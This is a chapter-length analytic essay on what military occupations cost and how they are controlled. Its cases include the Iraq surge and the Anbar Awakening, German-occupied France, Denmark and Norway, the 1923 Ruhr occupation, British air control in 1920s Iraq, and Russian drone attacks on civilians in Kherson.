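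The killing in Baghdad also continued after neighbourhoods separated. The Jaish al-Mahdi, a Shiite militia, cleared Sunnis out of mixed areas in the north of the city, then used those areas as bases to attack Sunni districts further south. The districts of Karkh and Mansour had formed a solidly Sunni area of more than 1.5 million people. By mid-2007 the militia had emptied perhaps half of it and was still advancing. Many Sunnis were still there to attack when the violence fell, so separation cannot have caused the decline.

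The second explanation is that the Sunni insurgents changed sides. In the Anbar Awakening, which began in autumn 2006, Sunni tribes and many former insurgents turned against their ally, al-Qaida in Iraq. The Americans paid them $300 a month each to guard their own areas as "Sons of Iraq".

Sunni groups had tried this at least four times before, and those attempts help separate the effect of the Awakening from that of the surge. In 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe offered to provide police, but the Americans assigned only about a dozen special forces soldiers to work with it. Al-Qaida killed many of the tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed. In 2005 al-Qaida drove another tribal force, the Hamza Brigade, out of the town of Al Qaim. A third group, the Desert Protectors, broke up largely because the coalition wanted its members to serve away from home.

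The fourth attempt most resembled the later Awakening. Seventeen tribal elders founded the Anbar People's Council in late 2005 and sent their men into the police. In January 2006 al-Qaida bombed a police recruitment drive and killed 70 people. By the end of the month it had also killed almost half the founders, and the council had disbanded. Al-Qaida attacked the Sons of Iraq in the same way and killed the Awakening's first leader in 2007, but this time more American soldiers were nearby to protect the movement.

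Biddle and colleagues conclude that the surge and the Awakening each needed the other. According to a policy brief on their study from Harvard's Belfer Center, the Sunnis who had changed sides revealed who the remaining insurgents were, where they were and how they worked, while American firepower protected the informers. This exchange was a way out of the circle of information and control that Kalyvas describes. The Americans began to solve their identification problem when people who had belonged to the insurgency, or lived beside it, decided to help them.

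The evidence that the surge reduced violence is weaker than the evidence against sectarian separation as the cause. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, reexamined the military's incident records and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Some of the evidence from Biddle and colleagues supports this, since they report that violence began to fall in Sunni districts eight months before it did in mixed ones. If violence began to fall in the mixed districts in mid-2007, it must have begun to fall in the Sunni districts in late 2006, before Bush announced any reinforcements.

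The extra troops cannot have started that decline, though they may have helped it spread. The great majority of the Sons of Iraq joined after April 2007, when the reinforcements were arriving. But the claim that the Awakening would have failed without the extra troops rests mainly on four earlier failures, and the level of protection was not the only thing that had changed since then. By 2007 Sunnis had suffered al-Qaida's brutality for longer and were losing Baghdad to Shiite militias, so they had stronger reasons to want American help. The interviews were also only with coalition officers, who may have overestimated their own side's role.

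Most plausibly, the Awakening made the larger difference and American protection helped it survive and grow. If so, the 30,000 extra soldiers, who cost $24 billion a year at the 2008 cost per soldier, would have achieved much less in a country where no large part of the insurgency was ready to change sides.

### Why soldiers from rich countries cost so much

Part of the explanation is opportunity cost, the value of what people and equipment could have produced if they had been used for something else. Suppose an occupier keeps 100,000 soldiers in a territory that yields $4 billion a year in oil and taxes. If each soldier could have produced $10,000 a year at home, the occupier gives up $1 billion in output and still comes out ahead. If each could have produced $100,000, it gives up $10 billion, more than the territory yields. The same occupation is therefore profitable only for the poorer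 country. Conscription doesn't avoid the problem, because the economy still loses what the conscripts would have produced, however little the government pays them.

Rising labour costs may also help explain why the colonial empires ended. In the nineteenth century, European powers had such an advantage in weapons that small forces could conquer large territories. Their opponents gradually acquired better weapons, and European soldiers' wages rose. Land and mines also became less valuable compared with what a rich country could earn from industry and trade. Colonial governments kept costs down by recruiting local soldiers and police, as Britain did in Malaya. But nationalism and two world wars also weakened the empires, and it is hard to say how much rising wages contributed.

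The budgets for Iraq and Afghanistan complicate the argument about wages. Up to 2014, the Pentagon received $1.5 trillion for its operations after September 2001. Only 13 percent went to military personnel, while 65 percent went to operations and maintenance and 20 percent to equipment purchases. Including ordinary salaries would raise the personnel share, and some of the operations money paid contractors' wages. Even so, most of the cost of an American soldier came from moving, supplying, equipping and protecting that soldier.

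Protecting soldiers also costs more as a country gets richer, because its people can afford to spend more to avoid deaths and are less willing to accept them. By 2014 Congress had provided $59 billion for mine-resistant vehicles and a fund to defeat improvised bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008 alone the vehicles cost $16.8 billion, about $90,000 for every American soldier in the two wars. Insurgents could make the bombs from old shells and cheap electronics.

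### The bill in the formula's terms

In fiscal 2008, 157,000 soldiers at $800,000 each cost about $126 billion, 87 percent of all funding for Iraq. The same number of European police officers, at about $147,000 each at that year's exchange rate, would have cost $23 billion. So the cost per soldier, *w*, was by far the most unusual part of the bill. The density of American troops, *d*, was low by the standards of past campaigns, and raising it to 20 per 1,000 residents at that price would have been very hard.

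The remaining $18 billion or so falls mostly under *A*. It paid for aid, diplomacy and the training of Iraqi forces, among other things. Much of what the formula would normally put under *A*, such as armoured vehicles, is already counted in the cost per soldier.

The United States also lost little output to resistance, because its economy did not depend on what Iraqis produced. Iraqis bore most of the losses, which included deaths, flight from their homes, and damage to pipelines and power lines. An occupier that wanted Iraq's oil for itself would have had to include much of that damage in *L*.

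Local enforcers were far cheaper than American soldiers. Members of the Sons of Iraq earned $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, so one American soldier cost as much in 2008 as 222 of them. Employing 100,000 of them would have cost $360 million a year, as much as 450 American soldiers. They also knew their neighbours, and spending more on American soldiers could not have provided that knowledge. But they had taken the job partly because al-Qaida had become their enemy too, and the Americans could not have hired them on those terms in 2003.

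## The Ruhr and German-occupied Western Europe: control through local officials

Germany invaded France, Denmark and Norway in 1940 and held them with much help from local police and civil servants, whose wages the occupied countries paid. It also took very large sums from all three countries. These occupations are the best evidence against the idea that holding a modern country always costs more than it yields. France and Belgium had a harder time occupying the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, in 1923, because miners, railwaymen and officials there refused to work for them.

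### The argument that conquest can pay

The political scientist Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can repress its opponents and compel the rest of an industrial society to collaborate. Many scholars in the late twentieth century thought instead that nationalism had made conquest unprofitable. In this "quagmire" view, a conquered population strikes, works slowly and supports guerrillas, so the occupier spends more on repression and finds less to take. Liberman tested this view against German rule in Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and in Western Europe in the Second, the occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc.

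Liberman thought that economic development makes this easier. A rich country has more to take, and few of its people grow their own food, so an occupier that controls jobs and rations can force them to choose between working and starving. Other scholars objected that a modern economy needs computers, photocopiers and foreign travel, which also spread subversive ideas. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999), a critical reply to Liberman's book, quotes his answer that video cameras, miniature microphones and computerised data banks have "more Orwellian than libertarian applications".

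Liberman defined profit narrowly. He compared what an occupier extracts with what it spends on controlling the population, and left out the cost of the conquest, retaliation by other states and the strategic value of the territory. On that basis, he judged an unwilling subject country to be worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. For example, if an ally would put 40 percent of its output into a shared war, a conqueror could expect about 20 percent from a similar country it occupied.

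### What France paid

The armistice of June 1940 left France with a government of its own, which Marshal Pétain moved to the town of Vichy. German troops held the north and west, and they did not enter the rest of the country until November 1942. Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the cost of the occupation. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, compared the payments with French output:

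| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | French output (billion francs) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 82 | 419 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144 | 392 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 157 | 424 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 274 | 493 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206 | 739 | 27.9% |

The output figures miss a large black market, so the true shares were somewhat lower. But the payments exclude what German forces seized, mostly in 1940. After adjusting for official price rises, Occhino and colleagues put the total at 111 percent of France's output in 1939. The indemnity France paid after losing the war of 1870–71 was 25 percent of a year's output.

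The German army could buy most of what it wanted. The Banque de France, the central bank, credited the daily charge to a German account, and German buyers spent the money on French goods. The Germans also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half and made those goods cheap. Under a separate trade agreement, France exported far more to Germany than it imported, and by the end of 1943 Germany owed France 118.8 billion francs.

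Germany left Vichy to raise the money for the occupation payments. Taxes covered 30 percent, borrowing 36 percent and newly created money 34 percent, while French officials held inflation down by enforcing rationing and price controls. French negotiators had complained that the Germans would be able to "buy the whole of France", and at first the Germans could not spend all the money. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, they cut the charge to 300 million francs a day in 1941 and had raised it to 500 million by 1943. They also conscripted 649,000 French civilians to work in German factories.

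French output shrank under this burden, but Liberman attributed the decline to a lack of raw materials, with resistance playing little part. In the cost formula, *L* (the occupier's losses to resistance) was small.

### How many Germans it took

The historian Robert Paxton's well-known figure of 40,000 German troops in France in the spring of 1942 covers only the security battalions in the northern zone, whose men averaged 48 years old. In *Were there really only 40,000 German troops in France in Spring 1942?* (2021), a discussion that Sid Guttridge started on a military history forum, contributors used lists of German units to estimate that combat divisions held another 249,000 men that May. Most of those divisions guarded the coast, and others were recovering from the fighting in Russia. These amateur estimates are based on the usual size of a division, but they at least separate the soldiers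 who policed France from those there to stop an invasion.

Germany had few police in France. The military field police, then its main force against the resistance, had about twenty groups of roughly a hundred men each, according to Chemins de mémoire's *German police and agents in Occupied France*, an article by the historian Thomas Fontaine. In mid-1942 the groups transferred to the SIPO-SD, the Nazi security police, which was also short of staff. France had about 100,000 police, according to Yad Vashem's *French Police*.

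| Force in France, spring 1942 | Number | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| German security battalions | 40,000 | 1.0 |
| German field police | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| French police | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| All of the above | 142,000 | 3.6 |
| German combat divisions | 249,000 | 6.2 |
| Total | 391,000 | 9.8 |

The densities assume a population of 40 million. The forces whose main job was policing came to 3.6 per 1,000 inhabitants, slightly more than the ordinary peacetime ratio of 3. The 3.6 figure is too low, because combat units also fought the resistance near their bases, and the table leaves out headquarters staff, the navy and the air force. But even with every combat soldier included, the density was half the 20 per 1,000 that planners later quoted for counterinsurgency.

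France paid Germany far more than the garrison could have cost. By the forum's estimates, Germany had about 435,000 soldiers in France in late 1941. That year's payments came to roughly 330,000 francs per soldier, or 34 times French output per head. An American soldier in Iraq in 2008 cost about 17 times American output per head. Even at that ratio, the German garrison would have cost only half of what France paid.

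### How French officials did the occupier's work

German officials usually presented their demands to the French government in Vichy, which turned them into laws or orders. Prefects, who represented the government in each department, passed these on to mayors and police. Factories and farms delivered the goods, and the Banque de France supplied the money to pay for them. At most stages, the person responsible was doing something close to a peacetime job. Germany needed people to set the demands and check the results, but it didn't have to collect taxes in thousands of French towns.

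French police also had the files, the language and the local knowledge that a foreign force lacks. In the autumn of 1940 the authorities ordered Jews in the occupied zone to register, and the Paris police built a card index from the returns. With this index, the Germans had largely solved the problem of identifying Jews before the arrests began. In July 1942 French police helped round up thousands of Jews in the city. According to Yad Vashem, they went on to register Jews for deportation, confiscate their property, run camps and escort trains to the German border.

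Resisters were harder to find because they did not register. The Paris police assigned the search to units called special brigades, which arrested nearly 3,200 people between August 1941 and August 1944 and handed most of them to the Germans, according to Pôle Jean Moulin, a French educational resource. The brigades broke up entire groups, including a communist youth organisation in 1942 and the Paris network of immigrant partisans in 1943.

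French leaders had their own reasons to cooperate. Occhino and colleagues describe a rough consensus in the political class that cooperation was a lesser evil and would serve France in the long run. Germany also held about a million French prisoners of war, and from 1941 it shot hostages after attacks on its soldiers. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, add that French nationalists disagreed about what the nation needed. Rivalry between parties and the international situation led some of them to accept the occupation or work with the Germans.

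It is harder to show that rule through local officials itself reduces resistance, because an occupier tends to trust local officials where it expects little trouble. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing municipalities near the line between the German and Vichy zones. The exact route of the line was locally arbitrary, so places on either side should have been similar apart from who governed them. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side, and argued that groups with a share of power had less reason to fight.

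Other researchers dispute this explanation. An article described in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* also finds more violent resistance on the German side, but attributes it to resisters attacking trains on strategic railways, which ran through the German zone. If that is right, the comparison is weak evidence on whether Vichy's authority made people more obedient. In either case, French police did the work, which saved German manpower.

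### Denmark and Norway

Germany relied even less on its own administration in Denmark. The king, parliament, courts and police stayed in place, and German diplomats passed demands to the Danish government. A Nuremberg prosecutor later said that the Germans had established no formal occupation authority there, according to a transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project. Denmark's central bank advanced the money for the German garrison and for large food exports to Germany, and Germany never repaid it.

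A German commissioner ruled Norway from 1940, and in 1942 he made Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small Norwegian fascist party, head of a subordinate government. Most civil servants and police officers stayed in their posts. Germany still had about 350,000 military personnel in Norway at the end of the war, for a population of three million. That is well over 100 per 1,000 residents, one of the highest densities in any occupation. But most of the soldiers were there to defend a very long coast against the British landing Hitler expected, so the density is a poor measure of how many troops it took to control Norwegians.

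Norwegians paid heavily for the occupation. *Cooperation on a purely matter-of-fact basis* (2014), a study of Norway's central bank, reports that the occupied countries covered 25 to 30 percent of Germany's war costs and that Norway provided 6 to 7 percent of that. Norway therefore paid for about 2 percent of the German war. Occhino and colleagues cite an older estimate that France provided 42 percent of the occupied countries' contribution. If the two estimates are comparable, each Norwegian paid about twice as much as each French person. But much of the Norwegian money went on feeding the garrison and building its fortifications, so Germany had less to use elsewhere.

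### When local officials became less useful

Collaboration weakened in all three countries in 1943, when Germany was losing the war and demanding more from the people it occupied. In France the labour draft gave young men a reason to go into hiding, and some joined armed bands in the countryside. From that summer partisans attacked French police as well as Germans. According to Yad Vashem, the police eventually stopped arresting Jews, and German and French fascist units took over the arrests. The Gestapo also replaced the French administration at Drancy, the main transit camp for Jews.

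Germany turned to people it trusted more. According to Chemins de mémoire, in January 1944 it had Joseph Darnand, head of a fascist militia called the Milice, put in charge of all French police forces. It also sent in police officers who had served on the Eastern Front and were used to more violent methods. A force like the Milice was loyal because no one else would accept its members, but for the same reason few people would join it or give it information.

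The Danish arrangement broke down in August 1943, after a summer of strikes and sabotage. Germany demanded that the government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused and stopped functioning, and the German commander declared martial law. Senior civil servants kept the ministries running, but the Germans no longer trusted the police. In September 1944 they arrested about 2,000 officers and deported them to concentration camps, and so lost most of the country's trained police.

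Norwegian teachers had already defeated an attempt to force them into a fascist union, and the police also became less reliable. In August 1943 the regime executed a police officer, Gunnar Eilifsen, for refusing to order the arrest of young women who had failed to report for compulsory labour. An occupier can frighten officials into staying at work this way, but it then has to watch them too.

France transferred a larger share of its output to Germany in 1943 than in any other year, even as its police became less dependable. Taxing and printing money require the cooperation of far fewer people than hunting partisans does.

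### The Ruhr in 1923

French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr on 11 January 1923, after Germany fell behind on the timber and coal it owed as reparations for the First World War. The two governments planned for a small mission of engineers, protected by soldiers, to supervise the mines and direct coal to France and Belgium. Accounts usually put the first force at 60,000 or more, in a district of about four million people. That was at least 15 soldiers per 1,000 residents, a much higher density than Germany later needed to police France.

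The German government stopped all reparations to France and Belgium and told officials in the Ruhr not to obey the occupiers. Mine owners refused to deliver coal, even for payment. Miners stopped work when soldiers arrived, and railwaymen abandoned stations and signal boxes, so coal already above ground could not be shipped out. In 1922 Germany had delivered well over a million tonnes of coal and coke a month. Almost nothing came out in the first weeks of the occupation, and deliveries stayed far below the 1922 level into the summer.

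The occupiers then had to replace the missing workers. France and Belgium set up their own railway administration in March and brought in thousands of railwaymen to run the trains, while soldiers and hired labourers loaded coal from the heaps beside the mines. The occupiers stopped coal shipments to the rest of Germany, imprisoned mine owners and mayors, and confiscated cash on its way to the strikers. They expelled more than 100,000 people, mostly officials and railwaymen with their families. On 31 March French soldiers fired on a crowd at the Krupp works in Essen and killed 13 workers.

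The strikers could hold out because the German government paid the wages of people who were not working and compensated their employers, largely by printing money. An American dollar cost about 18,000 marks on average in January and 99 million in September. By then the payments bought very little, and the rest of Germany had been without Ruhr coal for months. A new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the resistance on 26 September. In November the mine owners agreed to deliver coal and pay a tax on their output, and deliveries recovered. The last troops left the Ruhr in 1925, after a new international agreement on reparations.

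Liberman found that the occupation of the Ruhr did not pay in its first phase, but that the balance changed once the resistance ended. Brooks reports that Liberman attributed the early result to a lack of ruthlessness. France and Belgium did have to consider opinion in Britain and the United States, and Nazi Germany was later a much more ruthless occupier.

Besides how ruthless the occupiers were, the Ruhr in 1923 and France in 1940 differed in whether officials had their own government's backing to resist. Ruhr officials who disobeyed the occupiers were obeying the German government, which kept paying them from territory the occupiers did not control. French officials who disobeyed the Germans would also have been disobeying Vichy, and risking their salaries and pensions. The way the Ruhr resistance ended supports this explanation. Shootings and expulsions had not stopped it by the summer,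 and it collapsed when the money funding it became worthless. The occupiers helped cause this by cutting off the coal, so economic pressure seems to have achieved more than violence.

A refusal on this scale raises all three terms in the formula. The occupier must bring its own railwaymen, at a high *w*, and needs more people for each inhabitant. *L* also rises close to the full value of what the occupier came for, because a steelworks in Lorraine could not use coal that sat in a heap beside a mine in Essen.

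### How far the result extends

Brooks accepts that Liberman refuted the assumption that modern populations always resist, but objects mainly to his choice of cases. Liberman studied occupations in which the conqueror had won and had enough control to try to extract something, which leaves out the countries that were too hard to subdue. Some of what made France easy to defeat in 1940 probably also made it easy to hold. Britain might have been much more expensive to occupy if Germany had conquered it.

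Brooks also doubts that the Soviet Union profited from Eastern Europe, Liberman's only case after 1945. One estimate put the cost of the whole Soviet empire at up to 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of it spent in Eastern Europe. Liberman answered that the subsidies were smaller than what the East European countries spent on their own armies, which served Soviet purposes. Moscow had to intervene on a large scale only three times, which he also took as a sign that control was cheap. Brooks replies that the population may have stayed quiet because so many Soviet troops were already there. The same soldiers deterred both NATO and the local population, so their cost is as hard to divide between defense and occupation as that of the German divisions in France.

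His other argument is that a conqueror can take less from an economy that depends on skills and research. An occupier can ship coal, grain and machine tools home by train, but the most valuable people may leave, machines lose much of their value without the workers who know them, and investors will not finance new ideas if a conqueror may confiscate the results. This could make conquest unprofitable even if nobody resisted.

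German rule in Eastern Europe is hard to reconcile with the claim that ruthless occupiers extract more. Germany was far more brutal there than in Western Europe, yet it obtained much less per person. *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Alex Danchev's review in Times Higher Education, quotes Liberman as saying that West Europeans each contributed far more to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians, Russians or Greeks. He attributes this partly to their richer economies and partly to their willingness to collaborate. The Germans had also made collaboration harder in the East by abolishing the Polish state and murdering many of the people who might have run it. People who expected to starve or be shot whatever they did had little reason to comply.

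The western occupations also lasted only four or five years. France met 70 percent of the charges by borrowing and creating money, which it could not have done indefinitely. Occhino and colleagues calculate that the payments were equivalent to a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. In a later version of their study, quoted by The Wilson Quarterly (2008), they conclude that France probably reached the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". Liberman thought that occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis if the Allies had not rescued it. The police became less reliable in 1943, but this is only weak evidence against his view, because much of the change came from the expectation that the Allies would win.

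Danchev objects that Liberman's accounting omits the largest cost of conquest. Germany's conquests brought together a coalition stronger than Germany and everything it had captured, and Liberman himself says that such reactions make most expansion unprofitable. The effect was already visible in France in the spring of 1942, when Germany had about six times as many men in combat divisions as in the battalions guarding the French.

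## Control from the air: Iraq in the 1920s and Kherson since 2024

Germany could run France with few of its own people because the French administration already reached every town. Britain had no such administration to take over in Iraq, which its army had conquered from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. Most of the senior Ottoman officials had left, and British officers governed in their place, backed by an army largely from India. In the summer of 1920 a revolt spread along the Euphrates. Britain sent another nineteen Indian battalions, each of several hundred infantrymen, and two more squadrons of aircraft. The campaign cost about £40 million. More than a thousand soldiers on the British side died or went missing, and several thousand Iraqis died.

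### The decision to use aircraft

Winston Churchill became colonial secretary in early 1921 and had to cut the cost of holding Iraq. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), offered to hold the country with squadrons of aircraft and some armoured cars, supported by a few British and local troops. Trenchard also needed a peacetime role for the RAF, a new service that the army and navy wanted to break up. He could point to British Somaliland, where a dozen aircraft had just helped to defeat a rebel leader who had held out for two decades. Troops on camels, however, did much of the fighting there.

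At a conference in Cairo in March 1921, Churchill and his advisers adopted Trenchard's plan. They also agreed to make Faisal, an Arab prince who had fought beside the British in the war, king of Iraq. The RAF took command in October 1922 with eight squadrons.

British military spending in Iraq fell sharply after the change to air control. MERIP's *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of a book by the historian David Omissi, puts it at over £20 million a year before the change and under £3.5 million in 1925. Omissi concluded that by then air control had clearly kept British influence in Iraq without the expense of a garrison. The Otago Daily Times (1929) also reported a large saving: 33 battalions had cost £20 million in 1921, and the five squadrons in Iraq in 1929 cost less than a tenth as much.

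### Where the saving came from

Much of the saving came before the RAF took over, so aircraft do not deserve all the credit. In March 1922, seven months before the handover, Churchill told the House of Commons that troops were leaving faster than planned and that spending had fallen as a result (Hansard (1922)). Two years later a minister reported that the ground force had shrunk from nine battalions to four in the previous nine months, and credited the air force (Hansard (1924)).

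The garrison had therefore already fallen from 33 battalions to nine by about June 1923. Dividing the whole 1921 military budget among the battalions gives a cost of about £600,000 each per year. At that rate, removing 24 battalions would account for about £14.5 million of the roughly £16.5 million saved by 1925. The 1921 garrison was unusually large because of the revolt, and Britain would have sent some of those troops home under any plan. But ministers may have withdrawn them so quickly only because they knew that aircraft would take over, so the timing doesn't show that the RAF contributed little.

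Local soldiers also replaced some of the troops who left. With 800 men to a battalion and a population of about three million, 33 battalions come to about 9 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, and four battalions to about 1 per 1,000. But by 1925 the new Iraqi army had about 7,500 men, and Britain also paid several thousand levies, local troops under British officers, many of them Assyrian Christians. Counting both forces raises the density to about 5 per 1,000, excluding police. Britain saved money partly by using fewer soldiers and partly by using cheaper ones.

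Britain did not pay for some of the cheaper enforcers. A 1924 agreement required Iraq to spend at least a quarter of its revenue on defence. Iraq's revenue was roughly £4 million a year, so the agreement moved about £1 million of the cost to Iraqi taxpayers, which was small compared with the total saving.

The political bargains behind the new state were probably worth much more. Faisal's government gave posts to former Ottoman officers and to politicians who might otherwise have led another revolt. Many tribal sheikhs received tax concessions, control of land and legal authority over their own people in return for keeping order and helping to collect revenue. The effect of these bargains is hard to measure separately because they were made in the same years as the troop withdrawals and the bombing. Without them, Britain would have had to govern a hostile country from the air, which it never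 tried to do.

### Warning, bombing and submission

Air control usually began when an official told a tribe to pay its taxes or a fine, hand over a number of rifles, or surrender a wanted man by a certain date. If the tribe did not comply, aircraft dropped leaflets warning people to leave their homes. Pilots then bombed the villages and attacked the herds, and kept coming back so that nobody could return to sow or harvest. RAF officers called this an inverted blockade, because it kept people out of their homes instead of keeping supplies from reaching them. When the headmen gave in, the bombing stopped, and officials or police came to collect the fine and the rifles.

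In late 1923, for example, officials summoned the headmen of tribes near the town of Samawah that had not paid their taxes. Most stayed away, and aircraft bombed their villages, killing more than a hundred people. The punishment was indiscriminate, since bombing a village because its sheikh refused to pay could also kill a child in the next house. But the tribe could end the punishment by complying, which the German reprisals in Greece seldom allowed, and the sheikh usually had the authority to make his people obey.

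Aircraft could make such threats in places where a garrison would have been very expensive. Omissi's reviewer notes that aircraft extended colonial power into the marshes, mountains and deserts that had protected the Nuer of Sudan and the Bedouin of Arabia. A squadron could reach a rebellious valley the same morning, whereas a battalion might need weeks. The RAF therefore let Britain use fewer soldiers per square kilometre and spend less on roads, animals and outposts.

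Pilots could not work out for themselves whom to bomb, so the RAF relied on Arabic-speaking intelligence officers stationed in the districts. These officers paid informers, drew maps, got to know the sheikhs and sometimes flew with the pilots to point out targets. Satia (2014), in *Drones*, places this system in the history of American drone warfare, whose supporters also came to believe that constant surveillance and remote strikes would solve their tactical problems. Historians disagree about why Britain adopted air control. Omissi and Jafna Cox stress its low cost and supposed deterrent effect, according to the essay *Advancing Deterrence and Eradicating Agency*, while Satia gives more weight to the intelligence agents and their influence.

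### Where air control failed

The hardest test of air control came in the Kurdish mountains. Turkey still claimed the province of Mosul, and by August 1922, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1922*, irregulars from across the border had joined with Kurdish tribes to take ground in the north. Britain brought back Sheikh Mahmud, a Kurdish leader it had exiled after an earlier revolt, to rule the town of Sulaymaniyah and keep the Turks out. He soon declared himself king of Kurdistan.

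Bombing could force Sheikh Mahmud to leave a town, but only a garrison could stop him from coming back. Aircraft bombed Sulaymaniyah several times in 1923 and 1924 without removing him for good. In the spring of 1923 the RAF flew several hundred Sikh infantrymen to Kirkuk, and two columns of troops drove back the Turkish irregulars and entered Sulaymaniyah. When the soldiers left, Sheikh Mahmud returned. Iraqi troops and levies occupied the town in July 1924, but he fought on from the hills until 1927, rebelled again in 1930 and surrendered the next year.

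Bombing could also lose its effect as people dug shelters, hid in caves and marshes, or worked their fields at night. Lionel Charlton, a senior RAF staff officer in Iraq, saw wounded villagers in a hospital and gave up his post in 1924 because he objected to the bombing. His superiors defended the method as more humane than sending soldiers to burn the same villages. An army column could be as brutal, but its officers could question people before punishing them.

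Britain gave Iraq formal independence in 1932 and kept two air bases. In 1941 a group of Iraqi officers seized power and besieged one of the bases. The RAF fought off the siege with the help of levies, but Britain had to send ground troops from India and Palestine to restore a friendly government. Air power had worked best while Iraq's rulers and most of its army were on Britain's side.

### Drones over a city that Russia had lost

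Russian troops captured the Ukrainian city of Kherson in March 2022 and held it until November, when a Ukrainian offensive pushed them back across the Dnipro river. Russia had annexed the whole province in September, and it still claims the city. In the summer of 2024, Russian drone units on the far bank began systematically hunting civilians in the city.

The operators watch a live picture from the drone and choose each victim themselves, so this is not automated enforcement. At first they mostly used small commercial quadcopters, many of them made by the Chinese company DJI, which soldiers had altered to drop grenades and other explosives and which could fly back for another load. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) gives these quadcopters a range of 5 to 25 kilometres. Drones that explode on impact became more common in 2025. The drones save Russia the cost and danger of sending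 their operators into the city.

*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, as part of a coordinated state policy whose primary purpose was to spread terror. The commission interviewed 91 people from the area and established where 124 videos of attacks had been filmed. Telegram channels linked to the drone units had posted the videos, often with threats. One post read that in the "red zone", an area of about 45 square kilometres, "any movement is a target". Others told residents to go before the trees lost their leaves, which hid people from the drones' cameras.

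The *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), published that October by the same investigators, traces the attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river and coast. The investigators now also concluded that Russia was committing the crime of forcible transfer, by making life there so dangerous that people had to leave. Russia did not answer their questions. It has accused Ukraine of similar attacks on civilians in the occupied areas, but the commission had no access to those areas and could neither confirm nor rule out the accusation.

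### Casualties, departures and services

The casualty figures cover overlapping periods and areas, so they cannot be added together.

| Period | Area | Killed by short-range drones | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to mid-December 2024 | Kherson city | at least 30 | 483 |
| June 2024 to 10 March 2025 | Kherson and Beryslav districts | 146 | 1,405 |
| July 2024 to autumn 2025 | Riverside areas of three provinces | over 200 | over 2,000 |
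| May 2026 | Kherson city | 6 | 132 |

Human Rights Watch obtained the figures in the top row from the city council, and the commission took the next two rows from Ukrainian prosecutors and local authorities. The last row comes from UN monitors, as reported in the Kyiv Independent's *UN records highest civilian casualty toll in Ukraine since 2022*. Drones killed or injured about 68 people a month in the city in 2024 and 138 in May 2026. The May figure is weak evidence of a trend because it covers one month and comes from a different source, but nothing suggests that the danger has passed. According to the Kyiv Independent, short-range drones also caused more civilian casualties across Ukraine that May than in any earlier month of the invasion.

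In October 2026 the provincial governor said that drones were striking up to 6,500 times a week (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*). In August 2024 he had counted about 3,300 attacks in thirty days, or 770 a week. To protect people, Ukraine had strung nets across the front-line areas by July 2026, and service personnel there patrolled the roads and shot down drones (The Star, 2026, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*).

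The drone attacks have driven many people out of some districts. Antonivka, a suburb beside the river, had 4,570 residents in May 2024 and 2,300 in December. Human Rights Watch found that 1,700 people left in the last two months of the year. Artillery and mines also contributed, but many residents told investigators that drones were the deciding reason they left, often because drone attacks had burned down their homes. Those who remain are mainly older people, people who cannot easily move, and their carers.

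The people who stayed have lost most of the services a town depends on. Drone operators attacked grocery shops and delivery vans until nearly all the shops in the worst areas had closed. Buses and then taxis stopped running, so residents had to walk, which exposed them to attack. Between May and mid-December 2024, drone attacks prevented repairs at 37 damaged gas, water and electricity sites. A man from the neighbouring province of Dnipropetrovsk told the commission that drones arrived within 15 to 20 minutes if their operators saw anyone making repairs. The head of an ambulance service said that one repaired ambulance had lasted twelve days before a new attack damaged it. A woman stopped hanging her washing outside because it would show that somebody lived there.

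Even this may be expensive for Russia. If each strike used up a drone worth $500, then 6,500 strikes a week would cost about $170 million a year. Mukhina reports that 140,000 residents remained in Kherson, so that would be about $1,200 per resident, roughly three times what European Union governments spend per inhabitant on policing. The true cost is probably lower, because 6,500 was the peak and many drones return. But Russia gets no taxes or work from the city's people, so its only return is the damage to Ukraine.

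### How Russia governs the territory it holds

Across the river, Russia controls people in a more traditional way. It has appointed local politicians as governors, and its security services detain people they suspect of disloyalty. In July 2022 Yevhen Balytskyi, the head of the occupation administration in Zaporizhzhia province, decreed expulsion for "extremist activities", which included obstructing the administration and discrediting the Russian authorities. He said in 2024 that his administration had evicted whole families who opposed the war or had insulted the Russian flag, anthem or president.

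The commission found that officials usually detained people before expelling them, tortured some, and took their documents and belongings. In 2022 and 2023 soldiers forced them to walk 10 to 15 kilometres through a combat zone to the Ukrainian side. Later, Russian authorities drove people to the border with Georgia and handed them orders barring them from Russia, typically for 20 to 40 years. By 2025 more than 540 people had told the Ukrainian embassy in Georgia that Russia had deported them.

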